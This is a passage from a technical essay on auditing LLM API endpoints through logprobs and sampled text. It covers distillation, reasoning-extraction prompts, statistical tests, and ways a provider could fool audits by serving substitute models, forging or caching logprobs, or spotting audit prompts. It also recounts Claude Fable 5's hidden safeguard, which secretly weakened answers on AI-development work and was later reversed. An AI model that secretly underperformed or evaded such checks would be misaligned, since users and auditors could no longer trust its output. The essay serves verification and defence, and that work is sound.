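The advantage of the full distribution grows as the student improves. If the student's probabilities have reached 0.66, 0.23, 0.08 and 0.03, the remaining correction is only 0.0026, but the noise is still 0.46. It would take about 180 samples to average the noise down to the size of the correction. The full distribution gives the correction in one query, apart from small errors due to nondeterminism.

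These figures overstate what a copier would gain in practice. A student trains on millions of different contexts and applies what it learns in one to others, so much of the noise cancels out without anyone repeating a prompt. Sampled text also loses little information where the teacher is nearly certain. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the noise is only 0.02.

In an early speech recognition experiment, described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean measured how much a network gains from training on another network's probabilities. A network trained on all the data with ordinary labels classified 58.9% of test examples correctly. With only 3% of the data, accuracy fell to 44.5%. Replacing the labels in that 3% with the full probabilities from a network trained on all the data raised accuracy to 57.0%, recovering nearly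 90% of the loss. The gain could be much smaller for someone copying a language model today, because the ordinary labels in the experiment were correct answers rather than samples from the network trained on all the data, and a language model's developer has far more text to draw on.

A public endpoint returns at most a short list of probabilities, which is less useful to a copier than the full distribution. The O'Reilly article describes distillation from such lists as possible but not ideal. With only the top two logprobs in the example, a copier who rescales 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.78 and 0.22 would teach the student never to produce C or D. The copier can avoid this by treating the missing 0.10 as a single extra category. The copier also has to match the teacher's vocabulary to the student's. If one model treats "Tangier" as a single token and the other splits it in two, their probabilities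 don't correspond directly. Training on the teacher's text doesn't require this matching, because any model can split text into its own tokens.

### The reasons companies have given

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's unfiltered reasoning from users. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning as factors in that decision. OpenAI hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. That required letting the model reason freely, without training it to sound acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show users the result.

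This statement concerns the text of the reasoning, though people sometimes cite it to explain missing logprobs. A company could hide that text and still return logprobs for the answer, as OpenAI's current endpoint sometimes does with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, which doesn't mention competition, says customers may have to verify their organisation to get reasoning summaries from the latest models, "to ensure safe deployment".

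The documentation from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft lists restrictions on logprobs without giving reasons. The exception is OpenAI's change to the logit bias, which followed the attack on the last layer. The O'Reilly article attributes the wider withholding of logprobs to distillation, on the grounds that someone copying a model learns less from each answer without them. This is a reasonable inference, given how much noise the probabilities remove, but the documentation doesn't confirm it.

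It also doesn't explain some of the restrictions in Cai and colleagues' comparison. Bedrock and Nebius hosted open-weight models without returning logprobs, although anyone could download those models and compute the full distributions. Nebius cannot have had a lasting objection, because Chauvin and colleagues monitored 36 of its endpoints with logprobs later in 2025. A provider may not want to build and maintain a feature that few customers use. The O'Reilly article suggests something similar about developer controls in general, since most customers want a simple chat interface.

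None of the companies gives a figure for this cost on its pages. Sending complete distributions would certainly be expensive. For a 500-token answer from a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, they would take up 200 megabytes at two bytes per value. Sending only the top 20 tokens at each position would take about 80 kilobytes, with four bytes for each token's number and four for its logprob. Saving bandwidth is therefore a good reason to shorten the list, but it does little to justify removing the list altogether.

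### The distillation accusations of 2026

Anthropic made the most detailed accusations in February 2026, in a post titled *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of the prompts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Someone copying Claude could use the responses as a substitute for its hidden reasoning.

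In the same month, Google's threat intelligence group reported that someone had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. In a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to distil American models and concealing where its requests came from.

Anthropic said it had built classifiers to recognise suspicious patterns of use, including attempts to extract reasoning, and tightened checks on the types of account that the copiers had used most. It said it was also sharing information with other companies and working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Google said it had detected the campaign against Gemini as it happened and protected the model's internal reasoning.

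The companies based these accusations largely on their own account records, so outsiders can't check them. The companies also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic argued that the danger goes beyond lost business, because a copied model may have the original's capabilities without its safeguards against misuse, such as help with biological weapons. This argument applies to copying by any method, so it would justify withholding logprobs only if doing so prevented a significant amount of copying.

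Distillation is an ordinary technique. OpenAI's API reference describes a setting that stores a customer's outputs for use in OpenAI's own distillation product. The dispute is over who may copy a model and on what terms.

### Whether withholding logprobs prevents copying

If Anthropic's account is accurate, text is enough for large-scale copying. Claude's endpoint has never returned logprobs, according to the O'Reilly article, so all 16 million exchanges must have returned only text.

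DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 provided better evidence of what text alone can achieve. DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1, without using R1's probabilities. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of these examples, solved 47.0%.

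However, the examples included R1's full reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide. A copier who sees only final answers has to invent the reasoning steps or try to get the model to reveal them, using prompts like those in Anthropic's and Google's reports. DeepSeek's result therefore supports the competitive case for hiding reasoning much more than the case for hiding logprobs.

Withholding logprobs still makes copying less efficient. A company that can buy only a limited number of answers would rather get 20 probabilities with each token. Nobody has published a measurement of how much logprobs would have helped the copiers in these cases. But a rival that can get 16 million answers has enough text to make up for much of the missing information, while an auditor who sends a few dozen queries does not.

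The competitive argument for withholding logprobs does not apply to open-weight models, because anyone who wants to copy such a model can run it without the provider. A hosting company that withholds them protects none of the developer's secrets and prevents its own customers from checking what it serves.

### What partial disclosure would cost an auditor

Instead of giving complete logprobs only to vetted auditors, a provider could publish logprobs in a form that helps auditors more than copiers. Rounding is the simplest option, but it does little to stop distillation. Rounding a logprob to the nearest 0.1 changes the probability by at most about 5%, which is small compared with the noise in sampled text.

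Rounding to one decimal place would make an audit somewhat less sensitive. In the earlier example of a slightly altered model, the top token's logprob moves from −0.357 to −0.416, and both values round to −0.4. The second token's rounded logprob still moves from −1.6 to −1.5, and the third's from −2.7 to −2.5. The average difference, which Chauvin and colleagues use to detect changes, falls only from 0.083 to 0.075. Changes much smaller than the rounding step could disappear, though averaging can recover them if nondeterminism pushes some readings over a rounding boundary. Coarse rounding is more useful against attacks that depend on exact values, such as recovering the last layer.

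A limit on the number of requests would make a larger difference to copiers. Suppose a provider allowed each account 100 requests a day with logprobs, each returning them for one token. Hourly monitoring with the prompt "x" takes only 24 requests a day. A copier with 24,000 accounts could collect logprobs for 2.4 million tokens a day. If the 16 million answers in Anthropic's report averaged 500 tokens, collecting logprobs for as many tokens would take more than nine years. A copier learns more from each distribution than from a sampled token, so this figure overstates the protection, but the method would still be far too slow to be attractive.

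But such a limit would prevent larger audits of behaviour. At 100 queries a day, an outside auditor would need almost three years to send the 100,000 that Jones and colleagues generated for each dangerous substance. A limit of three calls a day, like the one the Gemini user reported, would also make change detection very slow, since a batch of ten readings would take four days.

With a one-token limit, an auditor could still detect most changes to the model's weights and measure yes-or-no answers, but could not check longer answers or memorised passages in one query. If the endpoint lets customers write the beginning of an answer, an auditor can check a 50-token passage one token at a time, using 50 queries. Few commercial endpoints allow this, and Anthropic stopped allowing it with its Claude 4.6 models, according to the O'Reilly article. By contrast, OpenAI's 16-token minimum for GPT-4.1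 on OpenRouter raises costs for auditors but not for copiers, who want long answers anyway.

A provider could instead shorten the list to the sampled token's logprob, as Together AI and Cohere did in March 2025. This would still work fairly well for auditing an open-weight model, because each token of an answer would give one value to compare with the reference. It would be much less useful for measuring rare answers, because the endpoint would return a rare token's probability only when the model produced that token.

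A provider could delay disclosure until rivals had less to gain from copying its model, for example by recording the logprobs for a sample of requests and publishing them six months later. Researchers could use them to check whether the model had changed during a study, but customers would learn of a fault long after it had affected them. The bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 lasted for weeks, so a six-month delay would have revealed them only after Anthropic had repaired them. The provider would also have to prevent undetected edits to the record before release, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it each day.

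xAI's current rules have a similar effect, because its older models still support logprobs and its newer ones do not. An auditor can watch a model that customers are gradually abandoning, but not the one that is replacing it.

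## What a probability check cannot establish

A probability check relies on numbers the audited company supplies. Even when those numbers are accurate, the auditor has to tell a change in the model apart from ordinary differences between machines. A dishonest company can falsify the numbers, or give auditors a better model than its customers get.

### Noise that averaging removes and noise that it doesn't

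In the revised version of their paper, Cai and colleagues conclude that nondeterminism in production systems defeats audits based on logprobs. Yet Log Probability Tracking, which averages repeated readings, detected a single step of fine-tuning. Much of this disagreement may arise because Cai and colleagues compare the endpoint with a reference computed on other machines, while Log Probability Tracking compares it with its own earlier readings.

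Suppose a reading $r$ of one token's logprob has three parts:

$$r=\ell+c+\varepsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the value the model would give in exact arithmetic, $c$ is a fixed offset due to the machine's hardware and software, and $\varepsilon$ is the fluctuation from one request to the next. Averaging many readings shrinks $\varepsilon$ but leaves $c$ as it was. If the provider has changed the true logprob by $\delta$, the two comparisons therefore measure

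$$\text{against a reference: }\ \delta+c_{\text{provider}}-c_{\text{auditor}}$$

$$\text{over time: }\ \delta+c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}$$

The offsets in the second line cancel if the endpoint's machines stay the same, but those in the first line cancel only if the auditor reproduces the provider's setup.

In the earlier four-token example, the swap lowers the top token's logprob by 0.059. Suppose that single readings fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.05 and that honest set-ups differ by up to 0.04. If the auditor takes 100 readings before the swap and 100 after, the standard error of the difference is 0.007, so the drop is about eight standard errors. If the auditor instead compares the provider with a reference, an honest provider's gap could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.04, and a dishonest provider's anywhere from −0.099 to −0.019. A gap of −0.03 is consistent with either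 provider, and taking more readings would not distinguish them.

Chauvin and colleagues' benchmark design is consistent with this explanation. They ran the original and altered models with the same software on the same type of GPU, so the offsets cancelled. The results don't show whether the method could tell an altered model from the original running on a different GPU. The researchers also treat a new GPU as a change worth reporting, because it too can affect the reproducibility of research, but an auditor who wants to accuse a provider of substituting a model can't count a new GPU as a finding.

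Offsets can cause false alarms even on one endpoint. If a provider serves daytime requests from one data centre and night-time requests from another, ten readings at noon will differ from ten at midnight even though nobody has changed the model, and the permutation test would register a change. In the live monitoring, each batch covered a full day, so a daily cycle would have averaged out.

An auditor who can compare many positions may still detect quantisation despite nondeterminism, because both the offset and the effect of quantisation vary from one context to another. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.04 across positions and quantisation adds independent shifts with a standard deviation of 0.06. The combined gaps then have a standard deviation of 0.072, and 400 positions are enough to measure that to within about 4%, which distinguishes it from 0.04.

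The auditor must still know that honest set-ups produce a spread of 0.04 rather than 0.07. *API-TAIL* lists choices that honest providers usually leave undocumented, including repetition penalties, default system prompts and the inference software. If a provider documents nothing, noise can therefore hide light quantisation, but it is unlikely to hide a switch to a much smaller model.

### Passing the check while serving something else

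Cai and colleagues also consider providers that evade audits. Besides quantising a model or replacing it with a smaller one, a provider could randomly mix replies from the genuine model and a substitute. It could also recognise benchmark questions and use the genuine model only for those.

Randomly sending some requests to a substitute model does little to protect a provider from detection if it reports the logprobs honestly. Suppose the substitute costs a fifth as much to run and answers 5% of requests, which saves the provider 4%. If the auditor can recognise a substituted reply from its logprobs, 59 requests give a 95% chance of receiving at least one. Diverting only 1% of requests raises the number needed to 299 but cuts the saving to 0.8%.

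*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of a relay's answers come from a model other than the one it claims to serve. Relays are services that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. The paper records how often a reference endpoint gives each answer to a set of test prompts, then estimates the share from the likelihood of the relay's answers. It counts a false alarm only when the test rejects an honest endpoint running in the reference configuration, so the false-alarm rate doesn't cover honest relays with other settings.

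These calculations assume that the provider diverts requests without looking at their content. A request that contains only the letter "x" and asks for one token is easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could keep using the old model to answer such requests, or store its logprobs and return them after the model changes. They argue that storing everything would take too much memory, and that storing only short exchanges would force auditors to use longer, more expensive prompts.

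The memory argument is convincing for long replies but weak for first tokens. At eight bytes for each token and its logprob, a top-20 list takes 160 bytes. A provider that handles a billion requests a day could store a day's first-token lists in 160 gigabytes. An auditor who asked for longer replies would then see the first token's logprobs from the old model and the rest from the new one. Stored values would also lack the usual fluctuations unless the provider added some. Chauvin and colleagues expect that getting caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

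Auditors can disguise their prompts as ordinary traffic, but the request for logprobs is harder to disguise because most chat applications don't need them. A provider could send every request that asks for logprobs to the genuine model and all other requests to a cheaper one. Both the text and the logprobs in the audited replies would be genuine, so no analysis of those replies would reveal the substitution. The auditor would have to send some requests without asking for logprobs and compare the text of those replies with the text of the audited ones.

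A provider could instead generate the reply with the cheaper model, then run the promised model over the finished text to obtain its logprobs. Scoring a finished text is cheaper than generating it because the model can process all the tokens together. Chauvin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, which roughly indicate the difference. If scoring costs a quarter as much as generating with the promised model, and generating with the substitute costs a fifth as much, the forged reply costs 45% as much as an honest one. Its logprobs would match the auditor's reference because they come from the promised model.

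### Checking the text against the stated probabilities

If an endpoint samples from its reported probabilities at a temperature of 1, a token given a probability of 0.70 should appear about 70% of the time. If the text comes from a different model, the token will usually appear more or less often, so comparing the reported probabilities with the observed frequencies can reveal the substitution.

Let $p_t$ be the stated probability of the most likely token at position $t$, and let $X_t$ be 1 if the endpoint produced that token and 0 if it produced another. Under honest sampling, $X_t$ has a mean of $p_t$ and a variance of $p_t(1-p_t)$, given all the earlier text. The earlier tokens affect $p_t$, but they don't help predict whether $X_t$ will come out above or below it. The deviations at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up. Over many positions, the statistic

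$$Z=\frac{\sum_t (X_t-p_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}}$$

should behave like a draw from a standard normal distribution. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is suspicious.

Suppose the provider in the four-token example returns text from the served model but reports the promised model's probabilities. For simplicity, assume the distribution is the same at every position.

| Token | Stated probability | Expected count in 1,000 tokens | Average count if the served model writes the text |
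|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 700 | 660 |
| B | 0.20 | 200 | 230 |
| C | 0.07 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 0.03 | 30 | 30 |

If the provider reported its logprobs honestly, the count of A would have a standard deviation of 14.5, so a shortfall of 40 gives a $Z$ of about −2.8. Keeping both error rates at 5% takes about 1,400 tokens, almost exactly as many as the best test on sampled text needed to detect the same swap. Measuring the gap from trusted logprobs took one to eight queries. Most of the efficiency of logprobs therefore depends on trusting the provider to report them honestly.

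The test still has some advantages over ordinary text tests. Every position in every reply contributes evidence, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat a prompt, and a few long replies may be enough. The test also needs no reference distribution, so it works on closed-weight models.

A probability check can't show that the provider is serving the promised model, because a provider that serves a substitute and reports the substitute's own logprobs will pass. With an open-weight model, the auditor can also compare the reported logprobs with those from a reference copy of the model. If they match, and tokens appear as often as the logprobs imply, the audited text probably came from the promised distribution. With a closed-weight model, the auditor learns only that the reported logprobs are consistent with the text.

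An honest provider can fail the test if it reports logprobs at a temperature of 1 but samples at another temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, token A would appear 91% of the time despite a stated probability of 0.70. The auditor can correct for a known temperature by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, but a top-k list omits some of the values needed to rescale. Repetition penalties and cut-offs such as top_p need similar corrections. *API-TAIL* doesn't assume that an endpoint obeys the sampling settings a customer requests, and an auditor using this test shouldn't assume it either.

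Sampling at temperature zero makes some forgeries much easier to catch, because the endpoint should then always produce the token with the highest stated probability. If another model wrote the text, the logprobs will show a mismatch at the first position where the two models give clearly higher probability to different tokens. Nondeterminism can explain an occasional reversal between two nearly equal tokens, but not the choice of a token with a stated probability of 0.20 over one with 0.70.

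The test is poor at detecting occasional forgery. If 5% of replies contain the substitute's text, the average shortfall for A drops from 0.04 to 0.002, and the auditor needs about 570,000 tokens. Counting only the top token also misses changes further down the list. A model that swaps the probabilities of C and D produces A as often as before, so the auditor has to count the lower-ranked tokens too, if the endpoint lists them.

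A provider could also pass the overall test by reporting averaged probabilities. Suppose the true probability of the top token is 0.9 at half of the positions and 0.5 at the other half. The provider could report 0.7 everywhere and still pass. Testing code and prose separately, for example, would reveal the averaging if the high probabilities were concentrated in one of them.

### From a detected shift to its cause

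Suppose the logprobs are accurate and have clearly shifted. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, shows that an outsider still can't deduce what the provider did. Let $P(w)$ be the promised model's probability for token $w$ after some prompt, and let $Q(w)$ be any other distribution that uses only tokens possible under $P$. A provider can add this amount to each token's logit:

$$s(w)=\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

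Adding $s(w)$ to each token's logit multiplies that token's probability by $Q(w)/P(w)$, so the endpoint serves exactly $Q$. A provider that retrained its model to produce $Q$, without adjusting the logits, would serve the same probabilities.

In the four-token example, the required additions are −0.059, 0.140, 0.134 and 0, the same differences the auditor saw between the promised and served logprobs. Altered weights or an edit to the original model's logits could produce them equally well. Camargo extends the argument to hidden prompts, altered internal activations, sampling settings and retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

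The proof covers only a single context, which limits its practical force. To imitate a retrained model after every prompt, the provider would need a different set of additions to the logits each time, and would probably have to run the retrained model to calculate them. By contrast, a fixed addition of 2 to one token's logit raises that token's log-odds by exactly 2 after every prompt, which a hidden instruction or further training would be very unlikely to do. Camargo accepts that logprobs, open weights and documentation can make attribution much easier.

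Camargo is particularly concerned about "probability placement", in which a provider secretly makes an assistant more likely to recommend a paying company's product. Censorship would not be obvious, because the assistant could still recommend competing products. The paper presents no evidence that any major provider does this, but Camargo points out that text watermarking already works similarly, by slightly favouring certain tokens so that software can later recognise the text.

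One proposed test is to ask an assistant to compare brand A with brand B, then B with A, and see whether the same brand wins both times. With logprobs, an auditor could measure each brand's probability directly instead of counting recommendations. A consistent preference for brand A could come from an advertising contract, but it could also come from training data in which brand A has better reviews.

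Large changes in measured performance can also have trivial causes. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026), an opinion article by the head of an AI hardware company, cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023. The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% because the later replies included extra formatting. Chauvin and colleagues note that the comparison involved openly different versions of the model, so it isn't evidence of a secret substitution.

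### Where the software records the logprobs

Logprobs show an edit to the logits only if the software records them after the edit. A provider that defines logprobs at a temperature of 1 could still record them before or after other edits. OpenAI's reported logprobs don't reflect a customer's logit bias, but the company might treat its own changes differently.

The earlier edit raised the probability of "Lisbon" from 0.089 to 0.419. Logprobs recorded after the edit would show the increase immediately, but logprobs recorded before it would still give the original value, −2.420. Even then, the auditor would see "Lisbon" in about eight of 20 replies instead of the expected two or so.

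The table shows what an auditor could see in each case if the provider reports the numbers honestly and the change is large enough to measure.

| Change | Visible in logprobs recorded before edits? | Visible in logprobs recorded after edits? | Does the text fit the earlier logprobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden prompt or retrieved documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered activations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
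| Edited logits | No | Yes | No |
| Different temperature or cut-off | No | Yes | No |
| Replacement of words in the finished text | No | No | No |

Logprobs recorded before the provider edits the logits are better for identifying the model, because changes to the sampling settings don't affect them, while those recorded afterward are better for learning what customers receive. A provider could return both at little extra cost, and the difference between them would show how it had changed the logits. If the provider doesn't document when it records the logprobs, an auditor who finds that the text doesn't fit them can't tell whether the provider forged them or recorded them before a legitimate edit.

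### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's capabilities and risks. In the card, Anthropic disclosed a hidden intervention that would make the model's help less effective for developing frontier language models, including work on training infrastructure and the design of AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the original wording, which Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

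Customers would not see when this happened. Anthropic's other new safeguards, such as those for cybersecurity and biology, visibly switched the customer to another model. The hidden safeguards would keep Fable 5 running but weaken its answers by modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors (which alter a model's internal activations) or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of training methods that includes LoRA. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

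Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the company feared speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Willison called the justification "pretty science-fiction" and objected to a model that secretly corrupted its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

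Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason. The card's changelog records the revision on June 11. In a statement reposted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them. It said it had chosen invisible ones because they could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

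Claude's endpoint returned no logprobs, so nobody could have used them to check for the intervention. Even with logprobs, routine monitoring with the prompt "x" would almost certainly have missed it, because that prompt has nothing to do with developing language models. An auditor sending prompts that resembled ordinary traffic would have needed about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Someone who already suspected it could have asked directly about training infrastructure, but would then have needed a reference or earlier readings to compare the logprobs with. Outsiders had neither, because Fable 5 was a new closed-weight model.

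Some of Anthropic's partners might have been able to make the comparison. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of vetted organisations can use with some safeguards removed. Suppose one of these organisations had logprobs from both models, and Mythos 5 ran without the hidden intervention. Close agreement on ordinary prompts but large gaps on prompts about training infrastructure would have been strong evidence that Anthropic treated the infrastructure prompts differently.

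Even then, the organisation could not have told which method Anthropic was using. Prompt modification, steering vectors and fine-tuning all act before the model computes its logits, so each changes the logprobs and the text together, and the text would still have fitted the stated probabilities. Complete logits might have narrowed the possibilities, since a change in the subspace they occupy would have pointed to fine-tuning of the last layer.

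Logprobs could also have made the safeguards easier to evade. A developer could have reworded a request several times and looked for a sudden shift in the probabilities, which might have revealed what triggered the intervention. Anthropic's worry about probing therefore applies to logprobs as well as to visible warnings. A large audit might also trigger a safeguard by resembling a distillation attempt, which Anthropic lists among the things that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to detect.

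The public learned of the intervention because Anthropic described it and a reader, Jonathon Ready, drew attention to the passage. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that companies might never disclose other hidden interventions. A company could apply one to a particular demographic group, political party or individual, and remove it quickly. An auditor's account might never receive the altered answers, so even an accurate check on that account would not show whether other people had received them.

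The article also argues that the safeguard plausibly contradicted Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how the model should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should be open about any way it is failing to help, but Anthropic had added software that secretly made its help worse. Forethought wants companies to apply such commitments to the whole deployed system and to promise not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions. It concedes that a promise alone is rather weak protection, and hopes that outside verification will eventually follow.

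### Anthropic's reports on faults and changed settings

A drop in quality may also result from a fault or a poor choice of settings. The infrastructure bugs that Anthropic acknowledged in September 2025 are an example. There were three of them, according to Panin, and they corrupted some responses and sent others to the wrong servers. One routing error affected only 0.8% of requests before it grew to its 16% peak. About 30% of active Claude Code users encountered it. (Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant.)

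An auditor could have discovered the problem sooner from the faulty servers' logprobs if the fault changed the probabilities. At the initial rate of 0.8%, the auditor would have needed about 370 requests, or just over two weeks of hourly monitoring, for a 95% chance of reaching an affected server. At 16%, the auditor would have needed only 18. But the auditor could not have determined from an unusual reading whether Anthropic had made a mistake or was deliberately using a cheaper model for some requests.

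If the sampling software picked tokens incorrectly, logprobs recorded before sampling would still look normal, because the model would have computed the right probabilities. To find the fault, the auditor would have to check whether tokens appeared as often as those logprobs implied.

Anthropic published another report in April 2026, after complaints about Claude Code. As Panin summarises it, the company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium and added an instruction to be brief, which made the code worse. A bug had also discarded earlier reasoning when a user returned to an idle session. Panin calls all three intentional degradation, but a bug is unintentional, and lowering a default setting doesn't show that Anthropic wanted worse answers. Panin also has a commercial interest in the argument, since the article urges businesses to run AI on their own hardware.

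None of the three changes altered the model itself. An auditor who sent prompts directly to the model's endpoint, with the same instructions and settings each time, would probably have seen steady logprobs. To detect the changes, the auditor would have had to record complete requests from Claude Code, including its instructions and reasoning settings, and test what happened when a session resumed after a break. According to Panin, a consumer class action accuses Anthropic of wrongfully degrading its paid Claude plans between March 4 and May 6, 2026. For the same reason, steady logprobs from the endpoint would not refute a claim about the applications that customers used.

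## Testing a model from its sampled text alone

Every API returns text, so an auditor who relies on text can test endpoints that have never returned logprobs, and doesn't have to trust any numbers from the provider. Text also shows what customers receive, including any words that the provider's software replaced after the model chose them. If such tests work well enough, providers could keep their logprobs private and auditors would lose little.

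Testing a model from its sampled text alone is difficult because it takes a lot of text. In the earlier four-token example, detecting the swap would take about 770 sampled tokens, even by an optimistic calculation. Researchers have tried to get more evidence from each answer by comparing whole answers or by choosing prompts that magnify small changes.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats an audit as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

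Counting identical answers would tell the auditor very little, because two 50-token answers from the same model seldom match word for word. Gao and colleagues instead use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Their Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

The test then compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets. For a reference distribution $P$ and an endpoint's distribution $Q$, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

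$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k(y,y')]$$

If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose an auditor asks the reference copy and the endpoint where a conference takes place, and collects two answers from each. The reference copy returns "held in Tangier" and "held in Morocco", while the endpoint returns "hosted in Tangier" and "hosted near Tangier". For simplicity, each word is one token.

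| Pair of answers | Source | Matching positions |
|---|---|---|
| held in Tangier / held in Morocco | Both from the reference | 2 |
| hosted in Tangier / hosted near Tangier | Both from the endpoint | 2 |
| held in Tangier / hosted in Tangier | One from each | 2 |
| held in Tangier / hosted near Tangier | One from each | 1 |
| held in Morocco / hosted in Tangier | One from each | 1 |
| held in Morocco / hosted near Tangier | One from each | 0 |

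The average is 2 within each set and 1 between them, so the estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1, or 2. The auditor can judge this number with a permutation test, as in Log Probability Tracking. The two other ways to divide the four answers into pairs both give an estimate of −1. (The estimate can be negative even though the true MMD cannot.) The original division therefore gives the largest of three values, so the p-value is one third. Four answers from each source would allow 35 divisions and a p-value as low as 0.029.

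The Hamming kernel has a blind spot. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability that token $v$ appears at position $i$, the formula above reduces to

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\sum_i\sum_v\big(P_i(v)-Q_i(v)\big)^2$$

The test therefore considers each position separately. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while another answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. Both produce each word half the time at each position, so their MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel can't distinguish every pair of distributions. They chose it because kernels that distinguish every pair often need far more samples.

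The evaluation covered five open-weight models, with ten answers to each of 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia. The altered versions of these models used lower numerical precision or carried a watermark. The method's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%.

That figure comes from comparing tokens. Commercial endpoints often return plain text, so a live audit has to compare characters, which is harder. With characters, the test's power was 100% against a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but only 7% against an 8-bit version, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%. The test always detected a swap between models from different families. It detected a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time, although a provider would find a smaller model from the same family the most convenient substitute.

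### Eleven Llama endpoints that differed

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, covering four Llama models. They accepted an endpoint if its answers fitted Meta's published weights at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. They repeated each test on ten samples and counted an endpoint as different only if at least half of the tests rejected it. Each audit with a single set of prompts cost a dollar or less.

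Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, DeepInfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed every test. The choice of prompts mattered, since Amazon's Llama 3 8B endpoint passed with Wikipedia passages and programming problems but failed with prompts that resembled ordinary chatbot requests.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers to the same prompt also resembled one another more than the reference copy's did. Sampling at a lower temperature than the researchers had requested could have caused this, even with the right weights.

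An endpoint can fail a test because of a trivial difference in its output, so a failure does not show that the provider used the wrong weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* applied the MMD test to Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's inference service, and the test rejected the endpoint every time. The service had dropped the space at the start of each answer. In a character-by-character comparison, the missing space shifts the rest of the text by one position, so " held in Tangier" and "held in Tangier" do not match at any position. With the space restored, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

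A pass is also weak evidence of full precision. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, yet all four of its endpoints passed. The test's low power against 8-bit models could explain this. The paper declares Liang's interest as a co-founder of Together AI and states that the team shared no results with any provider before publication.

### One answer to each prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times is expensive and looks unlike ordinary use, which could help a provider recognise an audit. The rank-based uniformity test sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. To compensate, the auditor generates many answers to the same prompt on a local copy of the promised model.

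The local copy then scores every answer. At each position, it ranks all possible tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer whose three tokens rank 1, 1 and 3 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10)/3, or 0.37. An answer with more surprising tokens scores higher. Of the five kinds of score the researchers compared, this one best separated original models from altered ones.

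Next, the auditor finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among the local answers. If 60 of 100 local answers score lower and four score the same, the auditor picks a random position between 0.60 and 0.64. If the endpoint runs the promised model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so over many prompts these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Positions bunched near 1 mean the endpoint samples unlikely tokens too often.

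The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the positions are. It compares each position with the place it would have if all of them were evenly spaced. With $n$ positions in increasing order, $u_1$ to $u_n$, it is

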